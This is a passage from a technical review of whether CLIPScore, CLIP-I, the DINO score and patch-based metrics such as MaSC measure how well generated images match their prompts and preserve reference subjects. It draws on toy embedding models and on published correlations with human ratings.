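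Real text encoders are closer to the version in the table. Lo used the text encoders of 18 models to measure the distance between captions of two coloured objects and the same captions with the colours swapped. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, the average distance was 0.237, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.97. Even the model with the largest distance had a cosine of about 0.95. The distance between two captions also limits the image–text score, because an image's cosines with the two captions can't differ by more than that distance.

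### What the impossibility proofs cover

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that if a CLIP-like space represents basic image content correctly, it can't also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation, however its makers train it. Their argument about binding goes as follows:

1. An image of two objects should be close to the embedding of each object and far from all the others. Kang and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem, whose solution is approximately the sum of the two objects' embeddings, rescaled to unit length.
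2. Giving an object a colour moves its embedding slightly towards the colour's text embedding. The size of the move is the same for two objects that the colour suits equally well, such as a car and a ball.
3. The embedding of a red car and a black ball is then car + ball + red + black, with suitable weights. The embedding of a black car and a red ball is the same sum, so no score can tell them apart.

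This is the toy model without its binding vector. The addition is correct, but steps 1 and 2 don't follow from the stated requirements because they assume more. To represent content, as Kang and colleagues define it, an image's embedding must have a higher cosine with the objects in the image than with absent ones. The toy embedding meets that requirement with its binding vector included. Lo restates the requirements for content and binding and shows that an encoder can satisfy both. His result implies that 512 dimensions are enough for scenes of up to 256 objects, though the margins may be tiny. He doesn't do the same for Kang and colleagues' conditions on negation.

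Trained encoders don't behave as step 3 implies either. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers to read the colour of a given object from CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene. On combinations left out of the training, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for texts, against 12% for guessing. This would be impossible if the two pairings had identical embeddings. Some of the accuracy may come from something other than binding, because classifiers still reached 66% for images and 85% for texts with encoders trained to ignore binding. But when they used the image–text cosine to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped for the same kind of scene, CLIP was right only 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. So the image and text embeddings each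 contain information about binding that the cosine between them barely reflects.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a different kind of limit, on how many combinations of documents a search engine can return. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query must score all k of them above all the rest, with a gap of at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

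d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. Queries that call for different sets have to be at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere. With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs and 3,296 for sets of a thousand.

The theorem covers every encoder, trained or not, but few faithfulness judgments need close to every combination, since an evaluator usually compares one prompt with a handful of images. The theorem also doesn't explain most of the failures that Weller and colleagues observed. They wrote 46 short texts about what people like, with queries such as "who likes apples?" that each had two right answers. The best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the right answers in its top two. The models they tested had at least 1,024 dimensions, but 12 were enough for the task when the researchers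 optimised the vectors directly.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove that if each query has few right answers, the number of dimensions needed for nearly the best possible margin grows only logarithmically with the number of documents. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs harder patterns of relevance for which single vectors need exponentially many dimensions. Nobody has shown that prompts and images form such patterns, so CLIPScore seems more likely to be limited by what its encoder learned than by its 512 dimensions.

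### When the cosine depends on arbitrary scaling

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear recommender models, which predict a user's interest in a film from the dot product of two vectors. Two films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first entry of every film's vector and dividing the first entry of every user's vector by three leaves every prediction unchanged, but the two films' vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Steck and colleagues prove that one common way of penalising large weights in training leaves this scaling arbitrary, while another determines it. They expect similar problems in deep networks but do not prove it.

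Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem disappears when training rescales the vectors to unit length, as CLIP's does. Stretching one axis would then generally change the vectors' lengths, which training doesn't allow. This defends the image–text cosine well, because CLIP's loss depends directly on that cosine. The defence is weaker for CLIP-I, because CLIP's training never compares two images. It doesn't apply to the DINO score, because DINO's training matches probability distributions rather than cosines. Steck and colleagues' proof doesn't show that the DINO score is arbitrary either, so only experiments can settle how well it works.

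### One vector for a whole picture

An image encoder pools the subject and its surroundings into one vector. Suppose an encoder gives the subject and the background equal weight, as perpendicular parts of the vector. Starting from a photograph of a terrier on a lawn, one generator correctly puts the same terrier on a beach. The two images share only the subject, so their cosine is 0.5. Another generator keeps the lawn but draws a different terrier, whose part of the vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the original terrier's. That image scores (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9, even though it shows the wrong dog. Real encoders learn how much weight to give each part, and an evaluator can mask the background to see how much it contributes.

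Pooling also makes small errors hard to detect in a busy scene. In Lo's analysis of embeddings that are sums of k perpendicular parts, replacing one part lowers the cosine by 1/k, or 0.05 in a scene with 20 parts. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested CLIP on 1,776 pairs of synthetic images that differ by a single edit, such as the colour of a tin, in scenes averaging about 21 detectable objects. The average cosine between an image and its edited version was 0.986, compared with 0.609 for unrelated scenes. An image can therefore have a CLIP-I of 0.98 despite an error that anyone would notice once it was pointed out. Most of the image–text encoders in the study were also worse at detecting the same edit when the caption described more of the scene.

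### The gap between image and text vectors

*Mind the Gap* (2022) reported that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in completely separate regions of the space. Researchers call this the modality gap, and *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector.

A small change to the toy model shows how the gap affects the scores. Suppose that 70% of the squared length of every image vector lies along one direction shared by all images, and 70% of the squared length of every text vector lies along a perpendicular direction shared by all texts. Only the remaining 30% depends on content. A perfect image–text match then scores 0.3, while two unrelated images score 0.7. The percentages are invented, but the resulting scores are not far from the real averages of 0.306 for photographs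 with their own captions and 0.609 for photographs of unrelated scenes.

In this version of the model, the image with swapped colours scores 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.282, which is 0.018 below a perfect match. Among the four generators that Ross and colleagues compared, the best and worst average scores differed by 0.028. A generator could therefore swap the colours in every image and lose less than that difference.

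If the gap between image and text embeddings were a fixed vector added to every image embedding, it would shift all images' scores for a given prompt equally, apart from the effect of rescaling to unit length, so their ranking would stay roughly the same. But the shift would vary from prompt to prompt, so a passing threshold of 0.30 could be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the difference between the average image and text embeddings accounts for most but not all of the gap, so even rankings within a prompt may not be entirely reliable.

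The cause of the gap is still disputed. *Mind the Gap* traces it to untrained networks, which map their inputs into narrow cones that training preserves. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a gap even in a simulation that starts without these cones, and attributes it to contrastive training. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) also finds a gap without the cones, but attributes it mainly to images containing more information than their captions. If so, the gap may be hard to avoid when judging whether an image matches its prompt, because any picture of a purple dog includes details that the prompt doesn't specify.

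### Can harder training or finer matching recover what is lost?

If training rarely includes swapped captions, adding some is an obvious remedy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with CLIP and called the result NegCLIP. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations, from 62% to 71% on attributes, and from 46% to 86% on word order. However, Lo points out that the shuffled captions in the word-order test are ungrammatical, so a model can reject them without using the image.

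NegCLIP's gains are much smaller on CompoSET. In this test, Delisle and Perona give an encoder an image, an edited version of it and a caption for each, and count a success only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would succeed 16.7% of the time. The CLIP model that NegCLIP was built from scored 4.4%, NegCLIP scored 7.0%, and the best of the 22 encoders scored 13.9%. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) also notes that gains from training on swapped captions often don't carry over to slightly different tests.

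An encoder that ignores the pairing still fails if one caption scores slightly higher with both images, perhaps because its wording is more common. The lowest scores therefore don't necessarily support Delisle and Perona's claim that encoders systematically favour the wrong pairing. Comparing types of edit is more informative. Encoders succeeded on 17% to 52% of cases where one object changed colour, but 21 of the 22 succeeded on less than 6% of cases where two objects exchanged colours. The toy model predicts this difference, with a cosine of 0.71 for the single change and 0.94 for the exchange. The exception was DreamLIP, which learned from detailed captions matched to images piece by piece and succeeded on 18.6% of the exchanges.

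Another remedy is to compare each word with each patch of the image, much as BERTScore compares the tokens of two texts. This should help with pooling, since a small object keeps its own patches, but it doesn't solve binding by itself. If each word is scored only by its best match, "red" matches something red in the swapped image, "cube" matches a cube, and the image gets a perfect score. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) similarly argues that splitting a caption into phrases is not enough. The scorer has to check that "red" and "cube" match the same patches.

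Several recent methods learn or impose such a check while leaving CLIP's encoders unchanged. Kang and colleagues trained a small network on the full grid of word–patch cosines. Accuracy rose from 20% to 40% on a binding test and from 31% to 64% on a spatial test, where chance is 25% for both. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) learns to match local features, which raised the score on a tightly controlled test from 1.4 to 15.1, while NegCLIP reached only 1.8. *BindCLIP* (2026) makes image regions and phrases compete for matches, and its largest gains are on relations.

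These results support Koishigarina and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's encoders hold information about binding that the ordinary cosine doesn't use. But the methods recover only part of that information, and less of it when the language is more natural. On longer captions with two objects swapped, Kang and colleagues' method improved accuracy only from 60% to 64%, even with a language model simplifying the captions first. Evaluators who adopt such a scorer would also need to validate it as a new metric, because a network trained on particular kinds of swap may do no better than NegCLIP on other kinds.

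## Does CLIPScore show whether an image matches its prompt?

Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to grade captions of existing photographs and had good evidence that it does this well. They compared its scores with three large sets of human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the scores and the ratings put every pair of captions in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

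| Human ratings | CLIPScore | Best earlier metric |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert: 17,000 expert grades from 1 to 4 | 0.512 | 0.501 |
| Flickr8K-CF: 145,000 yes-or-no judgments | 0.344 | 0.295 |
| Composite: 12,000 ratings | 0.538 | 0.524 |

CLIPScore did this without the human-written captions that the earlier metrics relied on.

Another test measured how often a metric gave the higher score to whichever of two captions most people preferred. When both captions were human-written but one was wrong, CLIPScore did so 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, the figure was 56.5%, against 50% for guessing. The raters saw a reference caption instead of the photograph, which favours metrics that use references, but even the best of those reached only 65.4%.

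There was less evidence on whole systems. Hessel and colleagues correlated the average CLIPScores of 12 captioning systems with two measures of human approval and got 0.59 and 0.63. They were concerned about having only 12 data points, which leave these correlations very uncertain. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for 0.59 runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.87.

They also reported where the score was weak. For news photographs, CLIPScore agreed with people's choice between two captions 65% of the time, while METEOR, which matches words against a reference caption, agreed 93% of the time. A news caption often explains why a photograph matters, which nobody can check from the image alone. When both captions were meant to be engaging, CLIPScore picked the one people found more engaging 57% of the time, no better than choosing by caption length. On clip art, it did worse than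 the reference-based metrics, though far better than chance.

### Choosing a caption and choosing an image

*Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*, a 2025 paper on training image generators, is typical of current research in using CLIPScore as its main measure of prompt match, on the grounds that it correlates well with human judgments. Hessel and colleagues' correlations can't establish this for generated images, because their tests compared different captions for the same photograph. Testing generators requires comparing different generated images for the same prompt.

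*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests both directions. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption may describe a tree in a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart in a tree. A metric passes the text test if the right caption scores higher for both photographs, and the image test if the right photograph scores higher for both captions. It passes the group test if it passes both.

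| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

Grading a generator is more like the image test than the text test, and CLIP did much worse on the image test. CLIP probably fell below chance because one photograph often scored higher than the other with both captions, which always fails the test. When the two photographs came from one series, with similar people, backgrounds and lighting, CLIP passed none of the image tests. This suggests that CLIPScore may be unreliable for comparing strong generators, whose images for the same prompt may look much alike.

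CLIP did best on 26 items where reordering the words usually changes what kind of thing the caption describes, as with "fire truck" and "truck fire". It passed 81% of the text tests and 42% of the image tests on these items.

Some Winoground items are difficult for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. Even if these groups don't overlap and CLIP failed every item in them, its group score on the other 68% would be 8/0.68, or about 12%, which is still below chance. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a group score of 75.5% for a question-based metric running on a recent vision-language model, so the items aren't impossible for a machine.

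### Generated images that outscore photographs

Ross and colleagues tested CLIPScore on generated images. They took prompts from Winoground and from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, excluding any that referred to people. This gave them 11,525 COCO images and 769 Winoground images from each of four generators. They scored these images and the original photographs with CLIPScore and with TIFA, VPEval and DSG, three metrics that turn a prompt into questions and use vision models to check the image. The table shows CLIPScore, as 100 times the cosine similarity, beside TIFA.

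| Images | CLIPScore, COCO | TIFA, COCO | CLIPScore, Winoground | TIFA, Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 30.6 | 83.0 | 21.5 | 66.8 |
| GLIDE | 28.9 | 64.7 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| Generator built on CLIP embeddings | 31.7 | 85.3 | 25.0 | 71.0 |
| Latent diffusion, version 1 | 31.2 | 79.2 | 24.4 | 66.3 |
| Latent diffusion, version 2 | 31.0 | 79.1 | 23.5 | 62.7 |

On both sets of prompts, three of the four generators had higher CLIPScores than the real photographs. On Winoground, experts had chosen the photographs to fit their captions, yet the photographs only tied with GLIDE, the weakest generator. On the question-based metrics, the same photographs scored 15 to 22 points higher than GLIDE.

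Ross and colleagues suggest that real photographs may score lower because they show richer, denser scenes. A simpler version of the earlier toy model, in which each thing in a prompt or an image has its own perpendicular unit vector, shows how this could happen. A prompt that names two things has a cosine of 1 with an image of only those two, but 0.71 with a photograph that also contains two others. The extra things don't make the photograph less faithful, so the lower score would be construct-irrelevant variance.

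Alternatively, a generator built on CLIP embeddings may have an unfair advantage on CLIPScore because both use the same representation of images. Its images could score highly whether or not people would see a better match. But this generator also came first on TIFA, VPEval and DSG for both sets of prompts, so at least part of its lead probably reflects better images.

The results for the two latent diffusion models fit the density explanation better. Question-based metrics check only what the prompt mentions, not whatever else is in a photograph. The photographs scored higher than both models on all three of these metrics, but lower than both on CLIPScore. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Ross and colleagues had no human ratings of these images, and latent diffusion models may also use part of CLIP to process their prompts. Either way, a generator that scores higher than photographs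 on CLIPScore doesn't necessarily follow its prompts better than the photographs match their captions.

Longer prompts also tended to get higher CLIPScores. On COCO, the rank correlation between score and prompt length was 0.29 for photographs, 0.28 for the CLIP-based generator, 0.50 and 0.42 for the two latent diffusion models, and −0.10 for GLIDE. Only the latent diffusion results were statistically significant. The question-based metrics correlated negatively with prompt length, from −0.45 to −0.94, as expected if a longer prompt gives the generator more to get wrong.

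The perpendicular vectors may explain why CLIPScore rises with prompt length. If an image contains four things, a prompt that names one of them has a cosine of 0.5 with the image, and a prompt that names all four has a cosine of 1, though both prompts are equally true of it. The size of the effect is less certain. A correlation of 0.29 across thousands of images would be highly significant, so Ross and colleagues apparently correlated averages for groups of prompts, and length may matter much less for any single image. It is still unwise to compare average CLIPScores from test sets whose prompts differ in length.

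### Does the score depend on the picture?

Ross and colleagues conclude that all four metrics make too little use of visual information. Part of their argument is that the scores barely correlate with three "visual properties":

- **Imageability:** how easily a word calls up a mental picture.
- **Concreteness:** how easily people can experience what a word refers to through their senses.
- **ImageNet overlap:** the share of the prompt's words that name object classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

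For CLIPScore on COCO, all of these correlations were between −0.12 and 0.12.

However, Ross and colleagues calculated all three properties from the words of the prompt, so the properties don't depend on the image. Even a perfect measure of prompt match would show no correlation with concreteness if the generators handled concrete and abstract prompts equally well. The near-zero correlations therefore don't show that CLIPScore is insensitive to the image.

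In a better test from the same paper, Ross and colleagues paired each prompt with a randomly chosen image. A metric that didn't depend on the image would have kept the same average, but they saw a "huge drop" for every metric, including CLIPScore. When they shuffled the words within each prompt, CLIPScore also fell, but less than the other metrics did, which agrees with the Winoground results. So CLIPScore does depend on the image, but it is still unclear which features of the image affect it.

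### Which parts of a prompt does it track?

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 metrics with human ratings of 2,400 generated images. The prompts fall into eight categories, each testing a different aspect of composition. For each category, the table gives CLIPScore's rank correlation with the human ratings and that of the best metric.

| Category | CLIPScore | Best metric |
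|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.282 | 0.772 (DA Score) |
| Shape | 0.291 | 0.520 (ImageReward) |
| Texture | 0.535 | 0.734 (ImageReward) |
| 2D spatial relations | 0.369 | 0.533 (VQAScore) |
| 3D spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.427 (DSG) |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.439 | 0.535 (HPS) |
| Number of objects | 0.223 | 0.526 (TIFA) |
| Complex prompts | 0.276 | 0.638 (VQAScore) |

No metric ranks first in every category. DA Score, VQAScore, DSG and TIFA all use a vision model's answers to questions, while ImageReward and HPS were trained on people's preferences between images. CLIPScore never ranks first or second. It ranks tenth for the number of objects, ahead of only two metrics, neither of which uses the prompt.

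Noisy ratings can't explain CLIPScore's low correlation for colour, because DA Score's correlation with the same ratings was 0.772. CLIPScore's correlation with the raters' true scores is therefore at most about 0.37 (0.282/0.772), using classical test theory's correction for noise. This bound is rough because the correction assumes linear correlations, and these are rank correlations.

CLIPScore's correlation with ratings of 2D spatial relations is 0.369, higher than that of DA Score, TIFA or DSG, even though CLIP is poor at telling which object is where. This may be because an image can't show a cup to the left of a plate unless it contains both objects. If the generators often left one out, a score that only reflected which objects were present would still correlate with ratings of the spatial relation. Kasaei and colleagues used images from older systems, including Stable Diffusion 1.4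 and 2, so the correlation could be weaker for generators that seldom omit an object.

Kasaei and colleagues also used all 12 metrics together to predict the human ratings. CLIPScore's coefficient was zero in four categories, negative in three, and positive only for non-spatial relations. Individual coefficients can be unstable because the metrics overlap, but CLIPScore seems to add little once the others are available. Kasaei and colleagues also object that CLIPScore's values fall in a narrow range. This is less convincing, since rescaling would widen the range without changing which of two images scores higher. A narrow range is a problem only if irrelevant influences on the score are large compared with the effect of how well the image matches its prompt.

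Ramos and colleagues list rank correlations from earlier publications, and most of these are even lower. CLIPScore's correlation is 0.300 on TIFA160, 0.168 on GenAI-Bench and 0.057 on RichHF-18K, three sets of human-rated images from 2023 and 2024.

### Newer generators

Recent image generators still often show something that a prompt mentions but doesn't ask for. The prompt may say that a bathroom has no horse in it, or that a coach is as fierce as a tiger. It may also describe something that a character only imagines or that is hidden from view. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight generators on 698 such prompts and found this kind of mistake in 41% to 73% of images, though they had chosen most of the prompts for causing trouble.

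CLIPScore tends to be higher when an image wrongly includes something the prompt mentions, since a picture with a horse in it is more similar to a text that contains the word "horse". Huang and colleagues compared pairs of images, one right and one wrong, that the same generator had made from the same prompt. CLIPScore and two scores trained on human preferences each rated the wrong image higher in 64% to 66% of pairs. This rose to between 69% and 72% when the unwanted thing spoiled the scene, and fell to about half when it was harmless.

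The prompts with negations show how this affects a comparison of generators. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, a multimodal model from Anthropic, label the images. In a held-out test, its labels for these prompts all matched the human labels. Their CLIPScores evidently include the factor of 2.5.

| Generator | CLIPScore | Images showing the excluded thing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.73 | 64% |
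| SD3.5-Large | 0.71 | 64% |
| OmniGen2 | 0.70 | 51% |
| SD3.5-Medium | 0.69 | 34% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.67 | 2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 43% |
| Nano Banana | 0.64 | 12% |
| Ideogram v3 | 0.61 | 8% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.80, so on these prompts, generators with higher CLIPScores generally failed more often. Anyone choosing a generator by CLIPScore would have picked Qwen-Image over GPT-Image-1.5, even though GPT-Image-1.5 almost never made the mistake.

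Most prompts don't raise this problem so obviously. Huang and colleagues sorted 10,000 random user prompts by wording, and only 202 fitted one of the four situations. But benchmarks include difficult prompts on purpose. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tags 20.3% of its English prompts for general images as tests of whether a generator obeys a negation. On such a benchmark, CLIPScore could penalise generators for following the prompt.

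Long prompts cause a different problem, because standard CLIP accepts only a limited amount of text. If the software cuts off the end of a prompt, the missing part can't affect the score. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark with long prompts, therefore uses Long-CLIP, a version that accepts more text. Evaluators could also exceed the limit by scoring images against automatically rewritten prompts. The two rewriting tools in Huang and colleagues' study lengthened the average prompt from 19 tokens to 118.

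### What is the score still good for?

The evidence for CLIPScore is strongest for gross mismatches, such as when a script has paired images with the wrong prompts. Ross and colleagues tested this directly with random images. The RichHF-18K results are also consistent with it. CLIPScore's rank correlation there is only 0.057, but its linear correlation is 0.302. A gap like this can arise when a score separates a few very bad matches from the rest but hardly orders the rest.

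CLIPScore can also check the topic of an image, and often its main objects. Hessel and colleagues tested it on 32,000 photographs, each paired with a true caption and a copy with one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" in place of "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. This test compared captions, so the figure may not apply to choosing between images.

Using CLIPScore to choose the better of two reasonable images is riskier, and the result can depend on the version of CLIP. *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) gives an example with two images generated from a caption about zebras grazing in the grass. OpenAI's versions of CLIP gave a higher score to an image with green land but no grass, while a version from the company Jina ranked the two images as people did. The paper uses this example to justify choosing Jina's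 version, but a single example doesn't show that Jina's version is better in general.

CLIPScore can roughly rank generators that differ greatly if the evaluator uses the same prompts and encoder for all of them. In Ross and colleagues' study, CLIPScore and three question-based metrics all ranked the CLIP-based generator first and GLIDE last. Ross and colleagues suspect that the metrics agree because they are redundant. That may be true of the question-based metrics, but CLIPScore correlated only weakly with them for every generator except GLIDE, so it provides fairly independent evidence for the ranking.

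CLIPScore seems less reliable for smaller differences between newer generators. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports CLIPScores for prompts that ask for written words in the image. Qwen-Image scored 0.802 and the later Qwen-Image 2512 scored 0.788, even though the later version got slightly more of the words right. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated how well each generator followed its prompts from 1 to 10, and gave Qwen-Image 3.04 and the later version 5.62. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts, but the generator with the higher CLIPScore received a much lower rating from the annotators.

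## Do DINO and CLIP image similarities show whether a subject was preserved?

When a user supplies photographs of her terrier, CLIPScore can't show whether a generated image depicts that dog, because it compares the image only with the prompt. Researchers usually measure this with CLIP-I and the DINO score, which average the cosine similarity between the embeddings of generated images and reference photographs. Ruiz and colleagues established this protocol in 2022, using photographs of 30 subjects (21 objects and 9 pets), 25 prompts per subject and four generated images per prompt. *Beyond Copy-Paste* describes their protocol as still standard in 2026, for video as well as images.

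### The argument for DINO

Ruiz and colleagues preferred the DINO score to CLIP-I, partly because CLIP-I is not trained to distinguish subjects that share a description, such as two different yellow clocks. They also contrasted DINO with encoders trained on labels. Training an encoder to label every terrier "dog" encourages it to ignore the differences between terriers. DINO is trained without labels, so its training does not encourage this.

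This argument addresses only whether the score falls when one terrier is replaced by another. A measure of subject preservation should also stay the same when the lawn, lighting or pose changes, and DINO's training does little to encourage that. Two large crops of one photograph usually share the lawn as well as the dog, and the training never matches two photographs of one dog in different places. The encoder may therefore learn to recognise the photograph as much as the dog. Ruiz and colleagues' description is consistent with this, since they say that the training encourages the encoder to distinguish unique features "of a subject or image".

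The DreamBooth paper included a survey on identity that compared its own method with an earlier one, Textual Inversion. DreamBooth won 68% of the comparisons and Textual Inversion 22%, with the rest undecided. DreamBooth also scored higher on both DINO (0.668 against 0.569) and CLIP-I (0.803 against 0.780). The survey therefore supports using either score to distinguish two methods that differ greatly, and gives no reason to prefer DINO.

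The DINO score also falls when a subject is badly wrong. Ruiz and colleagues trained the generator with the wrong word for the subject, such as "can" for a backpack, and sometimes got cylindrical backpacks. The DINO score averaged 0.454, compared with 0.744 with the right word.

DreamBooth also tested training without the term that keeps the generator producing varied members of the subject's class. The generator then stayed closer to the poses and surroundings in the reference photographs, and its images became less diverse. The DINO score rose from 0.684 to 0.712. Some of that rise may reflect a better likeness of the subject, but the score can't distinguish a better likeness from closer imitation of the photographs.

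### Agreement with human ratings

*DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test with 150 reference images, nine prompts for each and seven personalisation methods, for 9,450 combinations. At least two of seven trained annotators rated each generated image from 0 to 4 on how well it preserved the subject, considering its shape, colour, texture and any facial features.

*MaSC* (Bartkowiak, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared several metrics with these ratings on 7,135 of the combinations. DINO agreed with the ratings more closely than CLIP-I did when measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters (0.311 for DINO and 0.135 for CLIP-I). The annotators' alpha with one another was 0.658. CLIP-I was slightly ahead when measured by rank correlation, with 0.533 against DINO's 0.514.

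The two statistics disagree because alpha also penalises a difference in scale. For numerical ratings, its usual form is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average squared difference between two scores for the same image, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the pool. Suppose people rate three images 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a metric gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The metric orders the images perfectly, so its rank correlation with the ratings is 1. However, D_o is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3 = 0.117 and D_e is 0.134, so alpha is only 0.13.

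Much the same is true of CLIP-I. Across the seven methods in Peng and colleagues' results, the mean scores on a scale from 0 to 1 are 0.51 for the human ratings, 0.61 for DINO and 0.80 for CLIP-I. Rescaling CLIP-I could correct much of that mismatch without changing which of two images scores higher. Alpha is suitable for someone who wants to read 0.8 as a rating of 0.8. For choosing between images or generators, the rank correlations matter more, and they show no advantage for DINO. They don't establish one for CLIP-I either, because the gap is 0.019, Bartkowiak and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and many of the images share a subject, so they aren't independent.

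A single correlation over all the images also hides large differences between methods. Peng and colleagues calculated the ordinary correlation between DINO scores and human ratings separately for each method:

| Method | DINO and people | CLIP-I and people | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DreamBooth | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
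| DreamBooth LoRA | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| IP-Adapter-Plus | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

A user who generated several images with IP-Adapter-Plus and kept the one with the highest DINO score would do no better than by picking at random. Noisy ratings can't explain this, because the annotators' agreement with one another was still 0.60. The three methods at the bottom of the table all feed an encoder's features of the reference image into the generator. Their outputs may nearly all keep the subject's general look and differ mainly in details that barely affect DINO and CLIP-I scores. Peng and colleagues' examples fit this explanation, since DINO tended to score images higher if they kept the subject's overall shape, even when the face or texture was wrong.

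The scores do better at ranking whole methods. Across the seven method averages, the rank correlation with human ratings is 0.89 for DINO and 0.86 for CLIP-I. Their main error was to rank BLIP-Diffusion above DreamBooth LoRA, although people thought DreamBooth LoRA preserved subjects better (0.57 against 0.51). People also gave DreamBooth LoRA the highest rating for following the prompt and BLIP-Diffusion the second lowest. A generator that changes the scene as requested makes the whole image less similar to the reference, which may lower both scores.

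### Comparing only the subject

Bartkowiak and colleagues blame this problem on the practice of pooling a whole image into one vector. Their metric, MaSC, compares patches of the images instead:

1. A segmentation model, given the subject's name, marks which pixels of the reference image belong to the subject.
2. The image encoder of SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, turns each image into a grid of 1,024 patch vectors.
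3. For each patch of the subject in the reference, MaSC finds the most similar patch anywhere in the generated image.
4. The score is the average of those best cosines.

If F is the set of subject patches in the reference, with vectors rᵢ, and the generated image has patch vectors gⱼ, then

MaSC = average over i in F of maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, gⱼ)

This is BERTScore's recall, computed over the subject's patches instead of tokens. In the earlier terrier example, the wrong dog on the original lawn outscored the right dog on a beach. Comparing only the subjects would give the right dog 1 and the wrong dog 0.8. Real patch vectors don't separate subject from background so cleanly, because the encoder mixes information from other patches into each one.

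MaSC is a recall measure, so it doesn't directly penalize additions. If the generator draws the terrier correctly but gives it a fifth leg, every patch of the reference can still have a match in the generated image. MaSC also doesn't check whether the matched patches are arranged correctly.

The most useful test keeps the SigLIP2 encoder and changes only how the images are compared. Alpha was 0.369 with one pooled vector per image and 0.471 with masked patch matching. Replacing DINO with the much newer DINOv3 while keeping one vector per image raised alpha by only 0.034. Alpha depends on scale, so the rank correlations are a useful check. Masked matching also raised the rank correlation, though by less, from 0.557 to 0.611. DINOv3 had a lower rank correlation than DINO, 0.479 against 0.514.

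Bartkowiak and colleagues introduced the mask and the patch matching together, so their test can't show which one produced the gain. The matching rule clearly matters, because alpha fell by 0.462, almost to zero, when they counted only pairs of patches that were each other's best match. They argue that this rule is too strict for generated subjects that are only partly right.

Bartkowiak and colleagues designed the metric they tested, so an independent replication would be useful. MaSC also needs a mask for every reference image. They tried four ways of producing the masks, and alpha changed by no more than 0.012, so the masks needn't be exact.

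A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only about three-quarters of the 9,450 combinations. Bartkowiak and colleagues dropped an output if the segmentation model found the subject in less than 5% of the image, and dropped all of a subject's outputs if this happened with the reference image. They applied these exclusions to every metric, so the comparison is fair to the other metrics. But a nearly empty mask can mean that the generator failed to draw the subject, and a metric for subject preservation should detect that.

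### Real photographs of the same object

Real photographs allow a test that doesn't depend on ratings, because the photographer knows which object is in each picture. Bartkowiak and colleagues chose 50 objects from the existing ORIDa dataset, each photographed in ten different surroundings. They formed 2,250 pairs showing the same object in two places and 2,250 random pairs showing different objects. They calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

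The table shows these results alongside the two measures of agreement with human ratings. The DreamSim metric combines several encoders and is trained on human judgments of visual similarity.

| Metric | Alpha | Rank correlation | AUC on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-I | 0.135 | 0.533 | 0.800 |
| DINO | 0.311 | 0.514 | 0.848 |
| DINOv3 | 0.345 | 0.479 | 0.942 |
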